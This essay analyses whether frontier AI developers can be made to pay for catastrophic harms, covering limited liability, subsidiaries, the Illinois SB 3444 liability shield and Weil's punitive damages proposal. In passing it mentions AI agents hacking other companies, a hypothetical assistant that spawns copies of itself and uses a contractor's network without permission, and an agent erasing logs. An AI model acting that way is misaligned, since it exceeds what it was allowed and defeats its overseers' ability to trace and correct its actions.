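Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the main reason AI developers take too little care, and was surprised to conclude that it was not. He points out that the standard model counts only a firm's current assets and ignores its future profits and non-financial goals. He thinks Altman and Musk would not behave very differently if their companies each had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

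In his view the race for market share matters more. A start-up that falls behind may lose its investors within a year or two, while a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, so managers worry more about falling behind. Preventing everyday errors also helps sell the product, unlike safety work on rare disasters. As evidence he cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should have higher priority. He also argues that a developer has too little reason to consider the harm an accident would do to its competitors. He compares such an accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry.

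The events of 2026 fit his view but don't prove it. Anthropic had far more than $80 billion in cash by June, and that summer the public learned that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had hacked into other companies. Nobody knows whether these developers would have been less careful with less money, and the damage was small compared with a catastrophe.

His argument is weaker for very large harms. The owners of a company with $1.1 trillion to lose have a strong reason to avoid a $100 billion accident, so any remaining carelessness must come from something else, such as the race or overconfidence. But if the harm is ten times what the company is worth, lack of assets becomes a large problem again, and the race adds to it because the owners keep the profits of winning but bear only a small part of the harm.

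### How large the harm would have to be

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Any of the largest developers could pay $1 billion from its cash reserves.

BP has put the cost of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill at about $65 billion, which it paid over many years. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They could afford this because they went on selling cigarettes and raised their prices. An AI developer could spread its payments in the same way only if governments and customers let it stay in business.

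*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers cut off power to much of the north-eastern United States. It estimates that the attack would cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version.

We can estimate the loss from an epidemic by multiplying deaths by the value of a statistical life, the amount that US agencies consider worth spending to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of $13.7 trillion.

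| Harm | Approximate cost | More than $20 billion of insurance? | More than Anthropic's cash ($237 billion)? | More than its market value ($1.1 trillion)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's threshold | $1 billion | No | No | No |
| Deepwater Horizon | $65 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Tobacco settlement | $206 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattack on the US power grid | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Yes | Yes, barely at the low end | Possibly, in the worst version |
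| One million deaths | $13.7 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes, about twelve times over |
| Human extinction | No meaningful figure | Nobody could collect | Nobody could collect | Nobody could collect |

At $13.7 million per death, Anthropic's cash would cover about 17,000 deaths, and its market value would cover about 80,000. When Trout wrote, its $60 billion valuation would have covered about 4,400. The fundraising has therefore greatly increased the share of damages Anthropic could cover after a disaster that kills thousands of people, but only slightly increased it for one that kills millions.

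These comparisons overstate what a court would order a developer to pay. Juries do not use the government's figure and often award less for a death. American courts also commonly refuse claims for lost business when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage, which would exclude much of the cost of a blackout. A developer might therefore be able to pay every judgment against it and still cover only part of the harm.

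Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the company and the size of the harm. Small start-ups and many companies that use or adapt other people's models could not fully cover a $1 billion accident, but the largest developers could. For harms between $20 billion and about $200 billion, Anthropic and the big technology companies could probably pay, although the upper end would take nearly all of Anthropic's cash. From there to about $1 trillion, Anthropic's ability to pay would depend on how much its shares were worth after the disaster. Alphabet and Meta could probably pay more than Anthropic because they have other large businesses that an AI accident might leave intact.

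Every developer is judgment-proof against a harm of $13.7 trillion. Trout puts the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which would cover 8% of it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Even if Anthropic's owners expected to lose the full $1.1 trillion, Shavell's formula implies that the company would have no financial reason to take precautions that prevent $12 or less of expected harm per dollar spent.

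Raising more money will not necessarily close this gap, because developers spend most of what they raise on computing power for more capable models. If those models can also do more harm, the damage a developer might cause could grow faster than its assets, leaving it less able to pay for its worst accident.

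## How assets and claims are put beyond victims' reach

Owners can put some of a developer's assets out of victims' reach before any accident happens, although we have assumed so far that victims could try to collect all of them. Owners decide which company holds the assets, which one does the risky work and who gets paid first. They usually have ordinary reasons, such as cheaper borrowing or lower taxes, but victims can collect less whatever the motive. A legislature can also put assets out of reach by excusing a company from paying victims at all.

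### Splitting a business into small companies

New York taxis are a simple example. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) reports that taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s and that many victims could not collect what juries awarded them. One man, left permanently disabled, settled a $3.2 million award for $132,000. Most cabs carried only minimal insurance. A cab's main asset was its medallion, a city licence to operate worth about $275,000, and many owners had borrowed so much against their medallions that little was left for victims to seize. Owners of large fleets also divided them into companies with two or three medallions each.

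In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), Carlton held shares in ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance required by law. New York's highest court would not let an injured pedestrian sue Carlton personally just because his companies had little money.

The rule also protects a large company that owns a small one, so a parent can put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary or hand it to an outside contractor. Ringleb and Wiggins suspected that companies were doing this when their 1990 study, which compared more and less hazardous industries, found a 20% increase in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980. Che and Spier note that a 2002 study by Brooks found the opposite in the oil industry, where companies brought more work in-house after liability for spills increased, perhaps because they needed closer control over safety.

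*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares similar subsidiaries under different liability rules. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The decision gave new protection mainly to parents in places where courts had not already protected them. Their subsidiaries increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to the others, and seem to have done so by investing less in pollution control, not by producing more. These were routine emissions rather than catastrophes, but the study shows that a parent's liability affects how much care its subsidiary takes.

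A company can also try to separate its assets from its debts after the harm is done. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson, facing tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, used a Texas law to split a subsidiary in two. One new company took the business, and the other took the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy. Johnson & Johnson had promised the second company up to about $61.5 billion, so a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the company was not in financial distress and dismissed its bankruptcy case. If the parent had promised nothing, the victims could have asked a court to undo the split as a transfer meant to cheat creditors. That protection is weaker when a company moves its assets before an AI accident, because the future victims are not yet creditors.

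### Borrowing so that lenders come first

A lender with secured debt has first claim on a particular asset if the borrower goes bankrupt. Accident victims have no such claim and usually share what remains with the other unsecured creditors. Che and Spier show that secured debt can nevertheless make firms more careful, even though it puts lenders ahead of victims.

In their example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, which keeps its value and lets him earn $200. He has a 20% chance of causing a $1,000 accident. Extra care lowers that chance to 10%, which costs him $18 of effort and reduces expected harm by $100. The table shows how much he stands to lose under different rules, if lenders expect him to be careful and charge just enough to break even.

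| Arrangement | Owed to lender | Owner's stake if no accident | Value to him of a 10-point lower risk | Does he take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured loan of $300 | $300 | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| Loan of $300, victims paid first | $333 | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| Loan of $300, lender liable for damages | $400 | $100 | $10 | No |
| Secured loan of $500, with $200 taken out | $500 | $0 | $0 | No |

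A secured lender can take the medallion after an accident, so it risks nothing and charges no interest. If victims are paid first, the lender loses its money after an accident and charges 11% interest to cover that risk. The owner then has less to lose, and care is no longer worth $18 to him. With the secured loan, victims can collect only $200 instead of $500, but there are half as many of them.

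This result depends on the owner borrowing only what the business needs. If he can borrow another $200 against future earnings and spend it on himself, he gets $200 for certain. With the smaller loan, he expects only $162 after paying for care. So he takes the larger loan, stops taking care and leaves the victims nothing. In the full model, a firm that can take cash out cheaply enough will do this even if it could have paid for all the harm.

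The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in 1996 that secured debt and similar devices were destroying the American liability system. One such device is securitisation, in which a company sells future income, such as oil revenue, to a separate entity that stays outside its bankruptcy. Steven Schwarcz replied that the sale only swaps one asset for another, since victims can claim the cash if the company keeps it. To put the cash out of reach, the company has to pay dividends, buy back shares or raise salaries. In the taxi example, the owner would not do this if it wasted more than $38 of the $200.

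Che and Spier recommend a "Limited Subordination Rule." Lenders would keep their priority for the $300 the business needs, and victims would rank ahead of any further lending. The owner would then borrow exactly $300 and take care. A court or regulator would have to estimate how much a business needs to borrow, though Che and Spier think a rough estimate would do.

If the chance of an accident were as low as 0.1%, a lender who ranked behind victims would charge about 30 cents in interest on the $300, and the owner's stake would fall only from $200 to $199.70. That leaves little argument for paying secured lenders first. Over-borrowing would also gain the owner little, because taking out $200 would save only 20 cents in expected damages. An AI developer is therefore unlikely to borrow heavily just to escape liability for a rare catastrophe. It has more reason to use protection that costs almost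 nothing, such as a subsidiary or a law that removes its liability.

### Leased computers, AI-run companies and open weights

Developers already lease much of what they use. Anthropic rents computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and anyone harmed by its AI could not seize those companies' data centres. In October 2025 Meta moved its planned Hyperion data centre in Louisiana into a joint venture, 80% owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and agreed to rent it back. The deal helped Meta finance a $27 billion project, and there is no sign that Meta did it to limit what accident victims could recover. But in Che and Spier's model, renting an asset from a separate owner has the same effect on victims as pledging it to a lender.

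Leasing assets probably matters less for AI developers than for taxi companies, because most of what a frontier developer's shareholders could lose is expected future profit. Leasing mainly reduces what could be sold in a bankruptcy to compensate victims.

A subsidiary could shield more of a developer's assets. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a new subsidiary that has $10 million and runs autonomous agents for customers. If the law made only the operator strictly liable, victims' strict liability claims could reach only the subsidiary's $10 million and any insurance it had. Victims could still sue the developer for carelessness in training or testing the model, because limited liability does not protect a company from liability for its own conduct.

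Contracts can shift the cost too. Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says in a model bill for US states that developers routinely pass liability to customers who can do little to test the underlying models. One major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a term does not bind an injured stranger, who can still sue the developer. But if the contract also requires the customer to reimburse the developer, and the customer is rich enough to do so, the victim gets the money but the developer loses its financial reason to be careful.

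Some legal scholars want to put AI agents inside companies of their own for a different reason. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because an agent used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one did it.

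One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate to count legally, which would let a victim trace the action to the company and its owners. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The company would also own the money and computing power its agents need to pursue their goals. Its proponents expect the agents to avoid harm that would make the company lose those resources, even if the agents do not care about the law.

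A-corps would help when victims cannot find anyone to sue, but they might make the judgment-proof problem worse. An owner could put each agent in its own A-corp with, say, $50,000, just as taxi owners put two cabs in each company. Holding owners responsible helps only if courts apply the rule strictly, and "could reasonably have averted" sounds like a negligence test that owners who left everything to the AI might pass. Requiring each A-corp to have a minimum amount of capital or insurance would address the problem more directly.

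Open-weight models make it harder to apply either kind of rule. Someone can run a downloaded agent without registering a company for it. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026 warned that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model. Each can blame the others. Once people have copied the model, the original publisher also can't limit the damage by withdrawing it.

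### The Illinois liability shield

A statute can protect a company from liability even when the company has plenty of money. In February 2026 state senator Bill Cunningham filed Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. Quartz (2026), relaying a report in Wired, described OpenAI as a notable backer. The bill would protect any developer of a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

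The bill says such a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, which a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also have come either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

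To qualify, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report with the model. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, risk thresholds and security, and the developer can redact trade secrets. The developer needs neither document if it does not reasonably foresee that the model differs materially from one it has already evaluated. A developer that has written a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to the EU's requirements for general-purpose AI or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The Act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

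*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Wired this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, and that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Some trade of this kind is reasonable to argue for. If a harm is so large that damages deter little, society loses little deterrence by giving them up, and it may gain from safety rules that the developer has to follow in return.

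SB 3444 is a poor version of that trade. Its $1 billion threshold is far below what the largest developers could pay, so it would remove the threat of damages where that threat still works. Munis reports that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators in New York and Rhode Island draft bills that would increase developers' liability, called it "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for very little. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind does not usually matter legally when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove when AI is involved. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans and incident reports, and make developers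 liable for certain harms to children.

The threshold can also make a larger accident cheaper for the developer than a smaller one. Suppose a carelessly tested agent breaks into companies on its own and destroys $900 million of property. The developer could owe the full $900 million. But if the agent destroys $1.1 billion, a developer that meets the bill's conditions owes nothing. Under a liability cap, it would still owe the capped amount. Once an agent had done $900 million of damage, this liability would give its developer no financial reason to stop it quickly.

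The bill never reached a floor vote. The official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists three extensions of the bill's committee deadline before the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Another bill, SB 315, advanced. The Illinois Senate Democrats say it would require large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents.

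### Bills that would make suing easier

Several proposals in Congress would instead make it easier to hold developers liable. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A week earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Under that bill, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

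Making it easier to sue does not help when a developer cannot pay, but some of these bills include provisions that would. Murphy says his bill would make the heads of big AI companies "face prison time", a threat that does not depend on the company having money. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let a business that merely uses an AI system ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Businesses could not use this provision if the developer were bankrupt, so they would have a reason to prefer developers who can pay. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn would make developer and user jointly liable where both contributed to the harm, and would stop courts enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill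 Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation.

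### Making shareholders and lenders pay

Courts can already disregard limited liability, or "pierce the corporate veil", when owners have abused the company form, for instance by mixing its money with their own or running it as a sham. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, examined about 1,600 American cases and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them, but never to make the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay. Courts might use the doctrine against a developer that sets up a subsidiary with no assets to run dangerous agents, but they apply it unpredictably, and it doesn't help victims of a properly run company that caused more harm than it could pay for.

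Lenders and suppliers could also be made to compensate victims. In the taxi example, making the lender pay the victims made the owner less careful, because the lender charged for the risk. But Che and Spier find that lender liability can help overall because it removes the reason to over-borrow. It works best if lenders can see how careful the borrower is. A lender that could monitor this perfectly would insist on the right level of care, because it would otherwise pay for the accidents. A cloud company can measure how much computing a developer uses, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer took a worrying test result seriously.

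It would be simpler to let victims collect before the cloud companies do. In the earlier example of a bankrupt Anthropic, victims would then get 47 cents on the dollar instead of 31. If the cloud companies thought such an accident very unlikely, they would charge little extra for being paid after victims.

The most far-reaching proposal is to abolish limited liability for accidents. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) propose that shareholders pay, in proportion to their shares, any damages the company cannot. If a court ordered a developer to pay $2 trillion and it could pay only $1 trillion, someone who owned a hundred-millionth of the company would owe $10,000. Nobody would have to cover the share of another shareholder who had no money, which removes the fear that makes unlimited liability seem unworkable. California had a proportional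 rule of this kind until 1931.

Hansmann and Kraakman expected most of the benefit of their rule to come through the share price before any accident. Suppose investors think a developer worth $1.1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an epidemic that costs $13.7 trillion. Under limited liability, they ignore the $12.6 trillion the developer could not pay. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, shareholders would expect to owe about $12.6 billion a year on average, and managers who reduced the risk would raise the share price. This assumes that investors can estimate such a risk, and experts on AI disagree enormously about it.

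Critics of unlimited shareholder liability doubted that victims would collect. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that the shares would move to people and funds beyond the courts' reach, and that other investors would buy contracts that pay the same returns without making them shareholders. Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, pointed out that state courts often lack jurisdiction over shareholders who live elsewhere. Congress could solve much of the jurisdiction problem with a federal law, but investors could still avoid liability in the ways Grundfest described, especially if the company has investors around the world.

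The objection is weaker when a few large companies own much of a developer. Google and Amazon have both invested billions in Anthropic, and neither could easily escape a US court's jurisdiction. A rule limited to large shareholders would be easier to enforce than one covering all shareholders, and large shareholders are more likely to have some influence over safety. They could still sell their shares or hold them through a thinly funded subsidiary, so the rule would also have to apply to parent companies and to anyone who owned a large stake when the developer took the risk.

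## Harms that no court would be left to judge

Giving a developer more money, or making its shareholders liable, reduces what victims lose when a court can still order payment. Neither helps if the accident kills everyone or leaves no working courts. We can write the amount a firm expects to pay as

*expected penalty = chance of the harm × chance that someone can still sue and collect × amount the firm can pay*

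Insolvency limits the last term, which more money or insurance can raise. Extinction makes the middle term zero.

In the earlier example with three levels of care, a developer with $450 billion took partial care because an accident would cost it everything it had. If the same accident would also destroy the courts, the developer expects to pay nothing at any level of care, so damages give it no reason to take any. Switching from strict liability to negligence doesn't help, because nobody would be left to decide whether the developer had been careless. An insurer would never have to pay such a claim, so it has no reason to charge for the risk or check how the developer manages it.

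Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois bill, describes a hypothetical AI system in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The table prices each death at $13.7 million, as before, and counts only the eight billion people now alive.

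| Possible harm | Expected deaths | Expected loss | Expected penalty, firm worth $1.1 trillion | Expected penalty, firm with unlimited money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | 100 | $1.4 billion | $0.11 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Extinction | 8,000 | $110 billion | $0 | $0 |

If the firm had unlimited money, the penalty would be about twelve times larger, but still only about 1% of the expected loss. This result depends on probabilities that Weil invented. If extinction were a thousand times less likely, most of the expected loss would come from the smaller disaster, and the firm's wealth would matter a great deal. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI does come from disasters too large to compensate.

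Survivors of a severe collapse might have a valid claim but no judge, no records and no money worth collecting. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, adds the case of people who survive under the control of a misaligned AI.

### From particle colliders to AI

Lawyers discussed similar questions when a few scientists feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, did so in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, says Posner's book covers four risks that could end advanced civilisation or worse. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he called very conservative, and estimated that one American collider would cost society $100 million more than it was worth. He asked whether Congress or a regulator should stop the experiment.

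*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) considers lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, which the European physics laboratory CERN built near Geneva. Johnson notes that nothing in the law would prevent people from suing CERN for damages if it destroyed the planet, but no court would be left to hear the case.

In a 2016 article and a later lecture, the law professor Jonathan Wiener gave a broader explanation of why societies neglect such risks. According to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, societies can learn from experience to stop people depleting shared resources, but rare catastrophes give them little or no experience to learn from. Wiener also lists "underdeterrence" among the causes of neglect.

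This problem came up in the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic told lawmakers that it preferred deterrence to enforcement before any harm, with companies held responsible for "actual catastrophes." Weil replied in *Your AI Breaks It?* that Anthropic's chief executive had signed a 2023 statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, and that nobody could hold a company responsible after an extinction.

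### Would owners be careful to save their own lives?

Weil accepts that a developer's owners and managers already have a reason to be careful, because they would die too. But Weil says this reason is not as strong as it could be, since their own loss would be smaller than the loss of eight billion lives and all future civilisation.

Suppose a founder owns 2% of a developer worth $1.1 trillion, a stake of $22 billion. He values his own life at $13.7 billion, a thousand times the official figure, so extinction would cost him about $36 billion in total. Delaying a release for more testing would cost the company $1 billion, of which his share is $20 million. If he cares only about himself, the delay is worth it to him when it cuts the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 1,800. Extinction would cost society about $110,000 trillion, even counting only people now alive, so the delay is worth it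 to society when it cuts the chance by at least 1 in 110 million. The founder would therefore refuse a delay that cut the chance by 1 in 2,000, even though it would save four million lives on average.

Self-preservation deters the founder when the danger is large and obvious. If he thought a release had a 5% chance of killing him, his expected loss would be $1.8 billion, and he would need a great deal of profit to go ahead. But Posner pointed out that people demand disproportionately little to accept very small risks. Wages in dangerous jobs implied that workers valued their lives at about $5 million, but he thought $50,000 was closer for a risk as small as a collider disaster. Johnson objected that an unlikely death is just as great a loss. His objection applies to Posner's estimate of the harm, but people would still demand little to accept tiny risks.

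Fear also depends on what the person in charge believes, and Weil notes that people who study AI safety disagree deeply about how likely catastrophe is. If ten founders could each release a dangerous model and nine thought it too risky, the tenth, who is the most likely to have underestimated the danger, could still release it. Some founders may also expect AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill them, which would make them more willing to take the risk.

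Competition weakens the motive further. Suppose that, without rivals, the founder's delay would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000. That is worth $36 million to him and the delay costs him $20 million, so he would delay. If rivals are about to release similar models and his delay would cut the chance by only 1 in 10,000, it is worth $3.6 million to him, and he would not delay. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies, like Anthropic, went on building more capable models. They may sincerely believe that the world is safer with careful developers in the lead. But a developer who expects his rivals to go ahead anyway can keep building even if he fears for his own life.

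### When courts survive but cannot make the developer pay

Less extreme disasters can also leave a developer with little to fear from a court, even if it has plenty of money.

Sometimes nobody can trace a harm to its source. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and an epidemic that someone engineered with AI could be as hard to trace. An AI agent that shut down a power grid might also erase the logs that showed which model it was running. In other cases, the chain of cause and effect is too long for a lawsuit even if everyone knows the facts. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes a powerful model and helps its rivals catch up, which pushes the leading companies to release new models carelessly. If one of those models causes a disaster, its victims could not plausibly sue the developer that started the rush. Weil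 also doubts that anyone could sue over AI-generated election interference or misinformation, because the damage is spread across society.

A judgment may also come too late to influence managers. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and the US Supreme Court did not settle the punitive award, about $500 million, until 2008. If a developer discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $100 billion judgment twenty years away counts as about $15 billion today, unless the court adds interest. The managers who took the risk may also have left by then.

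A developer could also become too powerful for a court to control. One reader of Weil's summary thought that a company able to kill millions of people with AI would become a geopolitical superpower, with less reason to obey national law. Another thought that a developer might gain control of the future before a court could finish a complicated case. Weil answered that his proposal would not work well if developers expected no smaller accidents to come first. A more ordinary problem is that a foreign developer may have no assets in the victims' country. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

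### Developers that belong to governments

Governments are immune from lawsuits except where they have agreed to be sued. The United States agreed to pay for its employees' negligence in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but it kept immunity for "discretionary functions." *Litigating Catastrophe*, a note in the California Law Review, explains the test from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Berkovitz v. United States*. The government is immune if the employee had a choice and the choice was one of public policy.

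When the US Forest Service decides how to fight a spreading fire, its officials are making policy choices, so landowners usually cannot sue. They have a better chance when the Service deliberately burns dead wood, because its own rules leave staff less choice. A military agency that decided to deploy an AI agent despite a known risk would probably be immune for the same reason. If its written rules required a particular safety test and staff skipped it, victims might be able to sue.

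The Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow strict liability or punitive damages, so victims of a government AI would have to prove negligence and could collect only compensation. A private developer may share some of the government's protection if it builds a system to specifications the government has approved. The Supreme Court limited lawsuits over the design of military equipment on that basis in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988).

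Weil thinks damages would do little to influence governments even without immunity, because officials respond more to political pressure than to costs that taxpayers pay. Liability would therefore become much weaker if a government nationalised the leading developers. An international laboratory could be even harder to sue. CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from their courts, and a Swiss court dismissed a case against the collider on that ground. CERN has to offer outsiders some way to settle disputes, such as arbitration, but it largely decides what form that takes.

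### Stopping the danger in advance

A court can act before an accident by issuing an injunction, an order to stop doing something. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that money would not be an adequate remedy. No court would exist to award money after an extinction, which is a strong argument for an injunction beforehand.

Johnson's best precedent is a 1946 case from eastern Kentucky, *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* A mining company was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountain, and a railway feared a landslide onto its track. The trial judge refused to stop the mining because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The appeals court agreed that a disaster was unlikely but reversed him, holding that a "court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

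A plaintiff who sues over future AI harm must first establish standing. In a US federal court, that means showing an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to halt American participation in the Large Hadron Collider until the government had studied its environmental risks. The trial judge dismissed the case because the American role was too small for the law they relied on to apply. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected Wagner's appeal for lack of standing, reasoning that "speculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in fact."

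The Supreme Court has also been strict about standing based on the risk of harm. Mank (2010) reads *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) as refusing standing based only on the statistical probability that someone will be hurt, and prefers a "realistic threat" test. Chin (2015) examines how *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) affects environmental lawsuits. In that case, the Court held that lawyers and human rights groups who feared government surveillance lacked standing because the harm was not "certainly impending." A company that AI agents have already hacked would have a stronger claim, but it would have to show that another attack was likely. State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, and some are more generous.

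Plaintiffs who get past standing still have to prove the danger. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a woman's challenge to the collider because she could not give a "coherent account" of how it would destroy the Earth, SBS reports. She tried again in Münster, where the court relied on CERN's own safety reports, which ruled out any danger, and found no evidence to doubt them (*German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2012).

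Johnson explains why a judge would struggle with such a case even if both sides had good experts. US courts ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but the only test that could confirm the plaintiffs' theory would destroy the court. They also ask whether other scientists accept the theory, but here those scientists had a stake in the experiment. Weighing costs against benefits is no easier. When Johnson reran Posner's calculation with a value of $35,000 per life instead of $50,000, and research benefits of $350 million a year instead of $250 million, the $100 million loss became a gain of $1.1 billion.

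AI plaintiffs would have better evidence than the collider's critics did, because the heads of the leading developers have warned about extinction. But a court would need evidence about a particular model. Since *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a plaintiff who wants a federal court to stop an activity before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Most people would find a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction intolerable, but it would not meet that test in the ordinary sense of "likely."

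### Nuisance, endangerment and payment for risk

States and cities can avoid some of the trouble over standing by suing for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. San Francisco and Oakland have used it against five large oil companies, asking them to pay for sea walls to protect against future sea level rise. *Litigating Catastrophe* argues that such suits are most useful when no regulations cover the danger and the plaintiff sues whoever creates it. A suit against a frontier developer could fit that description, but new safety laws might block it. A federal appeals court dismissed New York City's climate case in 2021 partly because the Clean Air Act already governed emissions. Weil therefore wants any AI safety law to state that it does not block lawsuits.

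Many American states make it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death, so prosecutors can bring charges even if nobody is hurt. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an executive knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it. That is difficult even after people have died. In *People v. Warner-Lambert* (1980), a factory explosion had killed six workers, and the company knew that the dust in the air could explode. New York's highest court still threw out the homicide charges because prosecutors could not show that the company should have foreseen what set the dust off.

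Courts could also make developers pay people for exposing them to a risk. This would work even for a catastrophe that left no courts, because developers would pay beforehand. At the official value of a statistical life, a 1 in a million chance of death is worth $13.70, so a developer that imposed that risk on everyone would owe about $110 billion, which a company worth $1.1 trillion could pay. But American courts seldom award damages for risk alone. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a healthy railway worker for his fear of cancer after he had breathed asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. Under Weil's proposal, courts would instead charge a developer for the risk through punitive damages after its model had caused a smaller accident.

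## Charging for catastrophic risk through punitive damages in smaller accidents

Weil's proposal applies when a developer's model causes an accident small enough for a court to handle, and the accident shows that the developer also risked something far worse. The court would then add punitive damages for the larger risk.

### Raising damages when some harms go unpunished

The idea extends an older argument about punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer will have to pay. For example, a violation with a 25% chance of punishment should carry a penalty of four times the harm (*Deterrence and Damages*).

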